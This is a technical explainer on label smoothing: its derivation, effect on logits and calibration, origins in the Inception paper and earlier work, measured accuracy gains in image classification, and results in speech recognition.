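# Label smoothing: training classifiers on one-hot labels mixed with a uniform distribution

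## How label smoothing works

Label smoothing is a technique for training classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph "tabby cat" or "fire engine", and a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The training target for each example normally puts all of the probability on the labeled class. Label smoothing takes a small share of that probability, usually a tenth, and spreads it evenly over all the classes. The network, data and loss function don't change. The technique is meant to reduce overconfidence, the tendency of neural networks to give their predictions more probability than their accuracy warrants.

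### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier for K classes ends in a layer that outputs K raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits; z(k) stands for the logit of class k. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

The resulting probabilities are all positive and sum to 1, and the class with the highest logit has the highest probability. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter.

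Training compares p with a target distribution q. The standard measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the classes averaged over the target distribution:

H(q, p) = −Σ q(k) ln p(k)

Cross-entropy loss is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. A one-hot target, or hard target, gives probability 1 to the labelled class y and 0 to the rest, so only the term for y remains and the loss is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives to y. If that probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.99 it is 0.01. Gradient descent changes the network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of examples.

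Label smoothing applies to language models in the same way. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) treats next-token prediction as classification at every position in the text, with K equal to the vocabulary size.

### Why one-hot training has no finite optimum

The loss −ln p(y) is zero only when p(y) is exactly 1. Finite logits cannot produce this, because the exponentials of the wrong logits are always positive, so raising the correct logit always lowers the loss. For example, with ten classes and the nine wrong logits at 0, a correct logit of 5 gives a loss of 0.059, a logit of 10 gives 0.0004, and a logit of 20 gives about 0.00000002.

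Likewise, once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all of its logits by a constant above 1 lowers the loss on each example without changing any prediction. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) recounts the known result that when a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, training on one-hot targets drives the size of its weights, and therefore its logits, towards infinity. In practice, logits stay finite because training stops after a finite number of steps and the gradients shrink along the way, but larger logits would still lower the loss. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) connects this to overconfidence, because a network that already classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly can keep lowering the loss by raising its confidence, whether or not its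 accuracy on new inputs justifies the increase.

### The smoothed target and its optimum

Label smoothing replaces q with a mixture of q and the uniform distribution u, which gives every class 1/K. The formula comes from Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*:

q′(k) = (1 − ε) q(k) + ε/K

With K classes and a smoothing rate of ε (some papers write α or β), the target is 1 − ε + ε/K for the correct class and ε/K for every other class. The correct class's target is slightly more than 1 − ε because the uniform distribution includes the correct class too. At ε = 0.1 and K = 10, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. With the same ε and a thousand classes, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001.

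q′ is also the average one-hot target that would result from keeping each label with probability 1 − ε and otherwise replacing it with a class drawn uniformly from all K classes, including the correct one. Label smoothing uses this average directly, so it draws no random labels and never fully replaces a correct label with a wrong one.

Cross-entropy is at its lowest when the predicted distribution equals the target. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so the best gap between the correct logit and any other follows at once:

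z(y) − z(k) = ln[q′(y) / q′(k)] = ln[1 + K(1 − ε)/ε]

For ε = 0.1, the logit gap is ln 91, or about 4.5, when K = 10, and ln 9001, or about 9.1, when K = 1000. The gap grows only with the logarithm of K, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give about 13.7. As ε approaches zero, the labels become one-hot and the gap goes to infinity. At ε = 1, the gap is zero.

With label smoothing, each class therefore has one best vector of logits (up to a constant added to all of them), with a high value for the class itself and the same lower value for every other class. Beck and colleagues describe the vectors for the K classes as the corners of a symmetric simplex, which generalizes an equilateral triangle to higher dimensions. Training pulls each example's logits towards the corner for its class, whereas one-hot training would push them outwards without limit.

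The minimum loss equals the entropy of the smoothed target, −Σ q′(k) ln q′(k), which is 0.50 nats in the ten-class example and 1.01 nats in the thousand-class one. The wrong classes contribute 0.41 and 0.92 nats of these totals. A network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of ln K, or 2.30 and 6.91 nats. Even with a perfect fit, the training loss flattens well above zero, and losses at different smoothing rates are comparable only after subtracting the minimum for each rate.

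### The gradient

Because the target probabilities sum to 1, the loss takes a simple form in the logits: ln Σ exp(z(j)) − Σ q′(j) z(j). The derivative of the first part with respect to z(k) is p(k), and the derivative of the second is q′(k). So the gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability:

∂H(q′, p)/∂z(k) = p(k) − q′(k)

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a negative gradient raises the logit and a positive one lowers it. Under a one-hot target, the gradient on the correct logit is p(y) − 1, which is negative for any finite logits. Under a smoothed target, the gradient turns positive once p(y) exceeds a threshold. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), a paper on attacks that reconstruct training data from a model, gives an example with ten classes and ε = 0.1, where the threshold is 0.91.

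Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. With the one-hot label, the gradient for that class's logit is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so training raises the logit slightly. With the smoothed label, the gradient is 0.99 − 0.91 = +0.08, which is eight times as large and lowers the logit. If the wrong classes share the remaining 0.01 equally, each has a probability of about 0.001 against a smoothed target of 0.01, so training raises their logits.

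The table follows one example with ten classes as its correct logit rises and the nine wrong logits stay at 0.

| Correct logit | p(y) | One-hot loss | Smoothed loss (ε = 0.1) | One-hot gradient on z(y) | Smoothed gradient on z(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | −0.90 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.797 | 0.977 | −0.55 | −0.46 |
| 4.51 | 0.91 | 0.094 | 0.500 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 6.79 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.621 | −0.01 | +0.08 |
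| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.900 | −0.0004 | +0.09 |

With ten classes and a smoothing weight of 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds the other logits, taken as equal, by about 4.51. Increasing the gap further can reduce the one-hot loss by less than 0.1 nats, but it raises the smoothed loss, slowly at first and then at a rate that approaches 0.09 nats per unit of logit.

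### Two equivalent forms of the loss

Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the smoothed loss splits along the same line as the target does:

H(q′, p) = (1 − ε) H(q, p) + ε H(u, p)

The smoothed loss is ordinary cross-entropy at slightly reduced weight, plus a term that is smallest when the prediction is uniform. That term, H(u, p), grows without bound as the probability of any class approaches zero, so the optimum is finite. Many papers write it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from u to p, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The two differ only by the constant ln K, which does not affect the gradient. H(u, p) also reflects the spread of the logits, since it lies within ln K of the average distance between the highest logit and all the logits. Huang and colleagues use this relation to describe label smoothing as a soft constraint against unequal logits.

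This form also shows what happens when the right answer is uncertain. If annotators would call a blurred photograph a wolf 70 per cent of the time and a husky 30 per cent, then with unlimited data, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs those frequencies. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that the smoothed loss is lowest at a softened version of them, (1 − ε) times the true probability plus ε/K. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, that is 0.64 for wolf, 0.28 for husky and 0.01 for each of the other eight. The order of the classes stays the same for any ε below 1, so a network that fitted its targets perfectly everywhere would make the same decisions with or without label smoothing. Any effect on accuracy therefore comes from the imperfect fit that real networks reach on limited data.

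The other form comes from substituting the logits into the loss. Since ln p(k) equals z(k) minus a normalising term that is the same for all classes, a few lines of algebra, which Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, write out in full, lead to:

H(q′, p) = H(q, p) + ε [z(y) − mean logit]

The loss is now ordinary cross-entropy at full weight plus a penalty on how far the correct logit exceeds the mean logit. At the optimum in the table, the correct logit is 4.51 and the mean of the ten is 0.45, so the penalty is 0.1 × 4.06 = 0.41. Adding the one-hot loss of 0.09 gives the minimum loss of 0.50. The optimum is finite because, as the correct logit grows, the remaining cross-entropy shrinks exponentially while the penalty grows linearly. Beck and colleagues place label smoothing in a wider family of convex penalties on the logits, such as the sum of their squares, all of which give every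 example a finite optimum.

The penalty applies to the labelled class, which may not be the class the network ranks first. Zhou and colleagues rewrite the penalty as (ε/K) Σ [z(y) − z(k)] and observe that each wrong class scoring above the correct one contributes a negative amount. That part of the loss therefore falls as the wrong class's lead grows, an effect they call "error amplification". The name fits this term alone but overstates the effect on the full loss. When the correct class has a probability of only 0.1, the full gradient on its logit is −0.81, compared with −0.90 under one-hot training, so gradient descent still raises the correct logit, but by about a tenth less.

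### A second convention for the smoothing rate

Some authors spread the mass ε over only the K − 1 wrong classes. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the correct class 1 − ε and each other class ε/(K − 1). With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the targets are 0.90 and 0.0111, compared with 0.91 and 0.01 under the usual formula. The optimal gap between the correct logit and each of the others becomes ln[(K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε], which is about 4.4 for ten classes and 9.1 for a thousand.

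The two conventions describe the same set of targets with different numbers. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (Li, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2020) shows that a rate of ε in the usual convention equals a rate of ε(K − 1)/K in the wrong-classes-only convention. With a thousand classes, a rate of 0.1 becomes 0.0999, a negligible difference. With two classes it becomes 0.05, so "smoothing of 0.1" can mean a target of 0.95 or 0.90 for the correct class, depending on the convention. The paper also shows that smoothing preserves the most probable class as long as the wrong-classes-only rate is below (K − 1)/K, which is equivalent to ε < 1 in the usual convention. With two classes, a wrong-classes-only rate above 0.5 makes the targets favour the wrong class.

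### Calibration, expected calibration error and temperature scaling

To say that a network is overconfident one needs a way to compare its confidence, the probability it gives to its top class, with how often it is right. A classifier is calibrated when the two agree. In the example that Guo and colleagues use, 100 predictions each made with confidence 0.8 should contain 80 correct ones. The usual summary statistic is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences with weights proportional to the number of predictions in the bin:

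ECE = Σ over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a two-class classifier makes 100 predictions on held-out examples. In 60 of them, the larger logit exceeds the other by 4, which softmax converts to a confidence of 0.982, but only 53 are correct, an accuracy of 0.883. In the other 40, the difference is 2 and the confidence is 0.881, but only 29 are correct, an accuracy of 0.725. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.099 + 0.4 × 0.156, or about 0.12, so the classifier is overconfident by about 12 percentage points on average.

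Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct a classifier's confidences after training. It divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. A T above 1 softens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. One chooses T by minimising cross-entropy on labelled data that the network did not train on. In the example, the best value is very close to 2. The leads shrink to 2 and 1, and the confidences to 0.881 and 0.731. The ECE falls to about 0.004 on the same predictions used to choose T, though a proper evaluation would measure it on separate data. The classifier still gets 82 of the 100 right, because dividing all logits by the same positive number cannot change which one is largest.

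Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea back to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. They show that T is easy to fit because the loss is a convex function of 1/T, with a single minimum whenever the calibration data contain at least one error. If the data contain no errors, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, much as one-hot training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the logits, except that here only one parameter changes.

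Label smoothing acts during training and, unlike temperature scaling, does not adjust a finished network's confidence to match its observed accuracy. A ten-class network that reached its smoothed optimum at ε = 0.1 would have a confidence of 0.91 even on inputs it always classifies correctly, making it underconfident by 0.09 on those inputs. Label smoothing can therefore lower or raise the expected calibration error (ECE), depending on how overconfident the same network would have been with one-hot targets.

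A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that a classifier's errors are its least confident predictions. A classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time and outputs a confidence of 0.8 for every input has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help pick out the mistakes. For that reason Xia and colleagues, who study classifiers that may decline to answer, use "overconfidence" differently, to mean too little uncertainty, relative to other inputs, on a prediction that is likely to be wrong.

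## Image classification: the Inception result and its successors

The name "label smoothing" and the formula with a uniform distribution come from the 2015 paper on Google's Inception image classifiers, but softened targets are about thirty years older.

### Softened targets before 2015

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations*, described backpropagation, which computes a network's gradients layer by layer, starting from the output. Their output units applied the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any input x into a number between 0 and 1. These units can't reach exactly 0 or 1 without infinitely large weights, so they typically used 0.1 and 0.9 as targets, though they still described the targets as 0 and 1. The 1986 book chapter of the same name contains the same passage.

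Rumelhart and colleagues faced the same difficulty that one-hot targets pose for softmax. With a target of 0.9, the best input to the output unit is ln 9, or about 2.2. For a yes-or-no question with a single output unit, their targets match label smoothing at ε = 0.2, which gives the correct answer a target of 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. The two methods differ when there are more classes. Rumelhart and colleagues gave each output unit its own target and measured the squared error, so every wrong class got 0.1. For ten classes, the targets would add up to 1.8 and so would not form a probability distribution.

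*Improved Targets for Multilayer Perceptron Learning* (1988), an abstract from Bell Labs, comes closer to the modern form. It proposes training on probability distributions over the categories and scoring the network by relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). But those probabilities were meant to reflect how likely a particular input was to belong to each category, whereas label smoothing gives every wrong class the same share regardless of the input.

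The claim that smoothing itself is that old comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network makes fake samples and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) calls label smoothing "a technique from the 1980s" that the Inception team rediscovered independently. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) dates it to "at least the 1980s", but neither cites a 1980s source for this. The 1985 report is a plausible candidate, since Salimans and colleagues describe smoothing as replacing targets of 0 and 1 with values like 0.1 and 0.9.

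They also found a case where smoothing every label does harm. If the discriminator's target is a for real samples and b for fakes, its best output for a sample is (a × p_data + b × p_model) / (p_data + p_model), where p_data and p_model are the densities of real and generated samples at that point. Where the generator produces many samples and real data are almost absent, this output is close to b, and training does not push the bad samples there towards the real data. Salimans and colleagues therefore smooth only the labels of real samples and leave b at 0.

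### Why the Inception team smoothed its labels

Szegedy and colleagues wanted a regulariser, a change to training that makes a network fit its training data less closely so that it does better on new data. They saw two problems with one-hot targets. First, the network can overfit, because learning to give full probability to every training label doesn't guarantee that it will be right on new images. Second, the network becomes less able to adapt. One-hot training keeps widening the gap between the top logit and the rest, but the gradient on each logit stays between −1 and 1, so a large gap takes many steps to undo.

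A toy calculation illustrates the size of the effect. If training could adjust one image's logits directly, with a learning rate of 0.1, each step could lower a wrong class's logit and raise the right one's by at most 0.1 each. If the wrong logit were 20 higher, closing the gap would take at least 100 steps. Closing a gap of 9.1, the optimum under label smoothing with a thousand classes, would take at least 46. These counts don't carry over directly to a real network, where images share weights. Szegedy and colleagues offer the argument as an intuition and report no experiment that isolates the effect.

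"Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision" describes label smoothing as estimating the average effect of "label-dropout". The name comes from dropout, a regulariser that randomly switches off activations during training. Label-dropout would randomly replace some labels with draws from a fixed distribution u, and label smoothing trains on the average of the resulting labels.

"Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision" proposed using the prior over labels (the frequency of each class) as u, the distribution mixed with the one-hot labels, but its experiments used the uniform distribution. The choice hardly matters on ImageNet, whose classes are of similar size, but it matters more on unbalanced data. If two classes have 98 and 2 per cent of the examples and ε = 0.1, mixing with the prior leaves the average target for the rare class at 2 per cent, while mixing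 with the uniform distribution raises it to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 per cent, more than three times its true frequency.

Uniform smoothing reduced accuracy on the less common classes in a test by Zhou and colleagues, despite the extra probability it gives them. They used versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest. The baseline was focal loss, a form of cross-entropy that gives more weight to examples the network finds hard. Adding uniform smoothing raised overall test accuracy from 74.7 to 76.4 per cent. Accuracy rose from 71.6 to 80.8 per cent on the common classes but fell from 87.2 to 59.0 per cent on the less common ones. (The averages imply eight classes in the first group and two in the second.) They did not try smoothing towards the prior, so we don't know whether the original proposal would have avoided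 this drop.

### The ablation of 2015

The version of ImageNet that most papers use has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and 50,000 more for validation. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's top prediction is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the right class is not among its top five. Szegedy and colleagues trained their Inception-v2 network with ε = 0.1. To separate the effects of their changes, they reported an ablation table in which each row keeps all the changes above it.

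| Change added | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Inception-v2) | 23.4 | not given |
| RMSProp, a different optimiser | 23.1 | 6.3 |
| Label smoothing | 22.8 | 6.1 |
| First 7×7 filters split into layers of 3×3 | 21.6 | 5.8 |
| Batch normalisation in the auxiliary classifier | 21.2 | 5.6 |

Label smoothing reduced the top-1 error by 0.3 percentage points and the top-5 error by 0.2. The paper's text gives "about 0.2%" for both. Rounding can explain the mismatch, because a true difference anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 can appear as 0.3 when both figures are rounded to the nearest tenth.

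This is thin evidence for such a widely used method. The networks were scored on 48,238 of the validation images, so the 0.3-point improvement is about 145 images. If the networks with and without smoothing differed in which images they got right on a tenth of the set, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.14 points from the choice of images alone. Training adds more noise, because networks that start from different random weights end at different accuracies. Zhou and colleagues later found standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.18 points between repeated ImageNet runs of the same plain network. The Inception paper calls the improvement "consistent" but gives one pair of numbers and no repeated runs.

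Because the table adds changes cumulatively, it shows only what smoothing added to a network with RMSProp and without the last two changes. Szegedy and colleagues argue that the auxiliary classifier, a second output attached partway up the network during training, also works as a regulariser. If so, smoothing may improve the finished network, Inception-v3, less than it improved the one in the third row. Smoothing accounts for only 0.3 points of the 2.2-point improvement from the first row to the last, while splitting the filters accounts for 1.2.

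### Random labels in place of averaged ones

If smoothing is the average of random label changes, making those changes during training might work as well. *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) tested this. For each image in each batch, the method keeps the label with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws one uniformly from all the classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, about 9 per cent of the labels in a batch are wrong. The method does this again each time an image appears, so each image has its correct label for most of training.

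DisturbLabel's expected gradient equals the gradient of label smoothing, but its individual gradients vary around that value. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.91, the smoothed optimum for ten classes, label smoothing produces zero gradient on the correct logit. Under DisturbLabel, the gradient on that logit is −0.09 for 91 per cent of the draws and +0.91 for the other 9 per cent. These average to zero with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the weights keep changing.

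Xie and colleagues found that DisturbLabel cut the error of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 from 22.50 to 20.26 per cent when they trained on unaltered images. Dropout alone cut it to 19.42 per cent, and the two together to 19.18. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, DisturbLabel cut the error from 0.86 to 0.66 per cent with the full training set and from 10.92 to 6.38 per cent with only 600 training images.

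They also trained the same small network on the averaged targets, which amounts to label smoothing, and got nearly the same accuracy as with one-hot labels on both datasets. They concluded that the regularisation comes from the noise, which soft labels lack. That may be right for LeNet, but as a general claim it conflicts with gains others have since measured with averaged targets on larger networks.

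Xie and colleagues trained AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, with 5 per cent label noise. Its top-1 error on ImageNet fell from 43.1 to 42.8 per cent and its top-5 error from 19.9 to 19.7. These improvements are the same size as those in the Inception table. However, Xie and colleagues also lowered the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.43, to keep the combined regularisation from becoming too strong, so part of the improvement may come from that.

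### How large the gain is now

Later papers offer better comparisons, several with repeated runs. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, trained three image classifiers with and without smoothing as part of a study of the method's side effects. Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary smoothing with their alternative, MaxSup, and Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li (2025) compared it with theirs in *Label Smoothing++*. The table gives top-1 accuracy, which is 100 minus the top-1 error. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, in 100 classes. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

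| Data | Network | One-hot (%) | Smoothed (%) | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.09 | 69.54 | +0.45 | Zhou and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.41 | 76.91 | +0.50 | Zhou and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 75.96 | 77.37 | +1.41 | Zhou and colleagues |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 71.40 | 71.61 | +0.21 | Zhou and colleagues |
| ImageNet | DeiT-Small | 74.39 | 76.08 | +1.69 | Zhou and colleagues |
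| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 0.0 | Müller and colleagues |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-50 | 83.96 | 84.58 | +0.62 | Chhabra and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 76.16 | 77.05 | +0.89 | Zhou and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-101 | 79.11 | 79.19 | +0.08 | Zhou and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 68.06 | 69.65 | +1.59 | Zhou and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 72.1 | 72.7 | +0.6 | Müller and colleagues |
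| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 86.8 | 86.7 | −0.1 | Müller and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 79.98 | 80.66 | +0.68 | Chhabra and colleagues |
| SVHN | LeNet | 89.40 | 89.35 | −0.05 | Chhabra and colleagues |

Label smoothing probably improves an ordinary convolutional network's accuracy on ImageNet by about half a percentage point. The ResNet-50 figures have standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.11, so the difference between them is much larger than the noise. It is also slightly larger than the Inception team's gain.

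The gain of 1.41 for ResNet-101 is harder to trust because much of it may come from a weak baseline. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50 and normally scores higher, but here it scores lower when both are trained without smoothing and higher when both are trained with it.

Zhou and colleagues also raised ε steadily from 0.1 to 0.2 during these runs, which is unusual. A separate test on DeiT-Small suggests that the schedule matters little. A constant ε of 0.1 raised accuracy from 74.21 to 75.91 per cent, and increasing it during training added another 0.25 percentage points.

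With 90 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 200, the reported gains were smaller, at 0.27 points for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for ResNet-50, and MobileNetV2 lost 0.02 points. I would not rely on these numbers.

The standard deviations of all four plain networks match those of the longer recipe to two decimal places, and the means differ by 0.02 to 0.04 points. Separate runs on a different schedule would rarely agree so closely.

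The gain doesn't depend on network size in any simple way. MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, gains the least on ImageNet of the five networks that Zhou and colleagues trained. On CIFAR-100 it gains the most, while ResNet-101 gains almost nothing. AlexNet on CIFAR-10 gains 0.68 points in one study and loses 0.1 in another, but the two baselines are almost seven points apart, so the training set-ups must have differed considerably.

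The usual smoothing rate, ε = 0.1, may not be the best. Müller and colleagues found that a ResNet-56's accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving up to ε = 0.6, while smoothing slightly lowered an AlexNet's accuracy on the same images.

Gains tend to be larger where the classes look alike. Zhou and colleagues report gains of 1.08 points on a set of bird species and 1.37 on a set of car models. In video classification, Chhabra and colleagues measured gains of 3.26 and 3.86 points on two sets of human actions, using a network pretrained on sports videos. Zhou and colleagues found no clear benefit on damaged images. On copies of the CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and similar faults, the error was 35.9 per cent with smoothing and 35.4 without, a difference well within the spread of their results.

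Several methods are now reported to beat uniform smoothing. MaxSup penalises the logit of the network's top-ranked class instead of the labelled class, and reaches 77.69 per cent with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, against 76.91 for smoothing. Online label smoothing, which builds its soft targets from the network's own average predictions for each class, reaches 77.23 in the same comparison. The confidence penalty, which rewards high-entropy predictions, reaches only 76.58. Szegedy and colleagues mentioned this penalty in 2015 but did not try it.

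Label Smoothing++ keeps the correct class at 0.9 and learns how to divide the remaining 0.1 among the others, so that "truck" can get more than "frog" when the label is "car". On ImageNet-100 it raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 84.58 to 85.06 per cent. In both papers the new method beats the alternatives in nearly every test, which is common when a method's inventors run the comparison. The gain over ordinary smoothing is often about as large as ordinary smoothing's gain over one-hot labels.

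### A default, and its overlap with mixup and CutMix

In 2019, Müller and colleagues wrote that many leading image classifiers had used label smoothing since the Inception paper. *Bag of Tricks*, a 2018 collection of training refinements, also included it. The method became common largely because it needs little extra computation. Zhou and colleagues timed one epoch of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 3 minutes 51 seconds with one-hot labels and 3 minutes 52 seconds with smoothed ones. Label smoothing also needs no extra data or second network, and in the comparisons above it seldom lowers accuracy by more than a tenth of a point, so even a small average gain is enough to justify using it.

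Training libraries now offer label smoothing as an option. MosaicML's documentation page *Label Smoothing* reports better accuracy on all of the company's image classification benchmarks, but its summary of the effects gives no figures. MosaicML's parameter alpha is the weight that stays on the original label, so someone copying the usual ε = 0.1 from a paper would need to set alpha to 0.9.

Many of the same recipes also soften labels with mixup and CutMix. Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel, with weight λ on the first and 1 − λ on the second, and blends their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights their labels by the area each image occupies. If λ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the larger of the two label weights averages 0.75, which softens labels much more than label smoothing does when it leaves 0.9 on the correct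 class.

Zhou and colleagues write out the target for a recipe that uses mixing and smoothing together:

q′(k) = (1 − ε) [λ q₁(k) + (1 − λ) q₂(k)] + ε/K

Here q₁ and q₂ are the one-hot labels of the two images. For example, a blend might be 70 per cent tabby cat and 30 per cent fire engine, with a thousand classes. Without smoothing, the targets are 0.7, 0.3 and zero for everything else. The loss is then lowest when the cat logit exceeds the fire engine logit by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, but both must still exceed the other 998 logits by an infinite amount. With ε = 0.1, the targets become 0.6301, 0.2701 and 0.0001 for each of the other classes. The optimal gap between cat and fire engine stays at 0.85, while the optimal gap between cat and each of the other classes falls to about 8.7.

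So smoothing still changes the optimum when training also uses mixing. It also affects predictions on unmixed images, which mixing need not do. A network that recognised every blend and fitted its targets perfectly could still assign a probability close to 1 to the class of an unmixed photograph, whereas smoothing would keep that probability near 0.9.

Label smoothing should improve accuracy less when training also mixes images, because mixing already reduces overfitting. This matters most for the largest ImageNet gain in the table, the 1.69 points for DeiT-Small. DeiT is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and its standard recipe uses two mixing methods, mixup and CutMix. Zhou and colleagues switched both off to keep the training objective the same across the methods they compared, so their result probably overstates the benefit of smoothing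 in the full recipe. They derive the loss for mixed images but don't report DeiT-Small's accuracy with mixing on and smoothing off, which is needed to determine how much of the gain remains.

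## Speech recognition and machine translation

A network that transcribes speech or translates a sentence produces its output one token at a time, and label smoothing applies to each token as it does in a language model. A search algorithm assembles the output sentence from the probabilities at many positions, so smoothing can change the result through its effect on the search as well as on the network's predictions.

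### From tokens to sentences

A sequence-to-sequence network takes an input x, such as a recording or a German sentence. At each position of the output it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on x and the tokens so far. During training, the earlier tokens come from the human transcript or translation, and the loss is the cross-entropy for the next token, added up over all positions. K is around thirty when the tokens are characters and often above 30,000 when they are pieces of words. The probability of a complete output y with T tokens is a product:

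P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(end | x, y₁, …, y_T)

The last factor belongs to a special end-of-sequence token, which stops the output.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial outputs, extends each by one token, and keeps the best k of the results. Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "a" has 0.4, while the best next word has a probability of 0.5 after "the" and 0.9 after "a". Greedy decoding starts with "the" and produces a two-word output with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Beam search with k = 2 keeps both first words and finds the more probable output, which starts with "a" and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

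Word error rate, the usual measure for speech recognition, is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the output into the correct transcript, divided by the number of words in that transcript. BLEU, the usual measure for translation, runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. It is the geometric mean of the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a human translation, reduced if the output is too short.

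Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of the human text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/5 has a perplexity of 5. Perplexity depends on the exact probabilities, while BLEU and word error rate depend only on the output the search selects.

### Speech: which smoothing gave which result

Chorowski and Jaitly (2016), in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, trained a network to transcribe recordings of people reading Wall Street Journal text into characters. Its predictions were so confident that they left beam search few alternatives, even for words that sound alike.

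They tried two non-uniform kinds of smoothing. Unigram smoothing left 0.95 on the correct character and spread the other 0.05 over all characters in proportion to their frequency. Neighbourhood smoothing left 0.9 on the correct character and divided 0.1 among the characters one or two places away in the transcript. For the "a" in "train", "r" and "i" would each get about 0.036, and "t" and "n" about 0.014. They intended this to help the network recover after skipping a character, a mistake it was likely to make.

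| Targets | Word error rate (%) | With a separate language model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| Unigram smoothing | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Neighbourhood smoothing | 10.7 | 6.7 |

The often-quoted 7.0 therefore comes from unigram smoothing and the 6.7 from neighbourhood smoothing. Müller and colleagues list both simply as results of label smoothing, so readers could think the uniform version produced them. Each figure in the table averages two runs, and the order of the two variants reverses without the language model, so it is unclear from these data which is better.

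Chorowski and Jaitly also tested whether smoothing improved the predictions or only the search. They varied the softmax temperature of the one-hot network, which cannot change greedy decoding because the most probable character stays the same. Higher temperatures improved its beam search, as long as the researchers restricted when a transcript could end. The network trained with neighbourhood smoothing had a greedy error rate nearly 3 percentage points lower, and changing its temperature did not help further. Smoothing had therefore improved its next-character predictions, whether or not it also helped the search.

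Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) reported the missing result for uniform smoothing in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*. On the same task without a language model, uniform smoothing cut the error rate from 14.2 to 11.3 per cent, or by about a fifth. Six runs with unigram smoothing averaged 11.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.35, so the two methods are hard to tell apart.

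The gain was smaller on a much larger dataset. Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, trained on 12,500 hours of Google voice searches. Uniform smoothing reduced the word error rate from 7.1 to 6.7 per cent, removing about one error in eighteen. A regulariser should help less when there is more data to prevent overfitting, but the amount of data may not be the only reason for the smaller gain, because Chiu and colleagues added smoothing after several other improvements and reported a single figure for each step.

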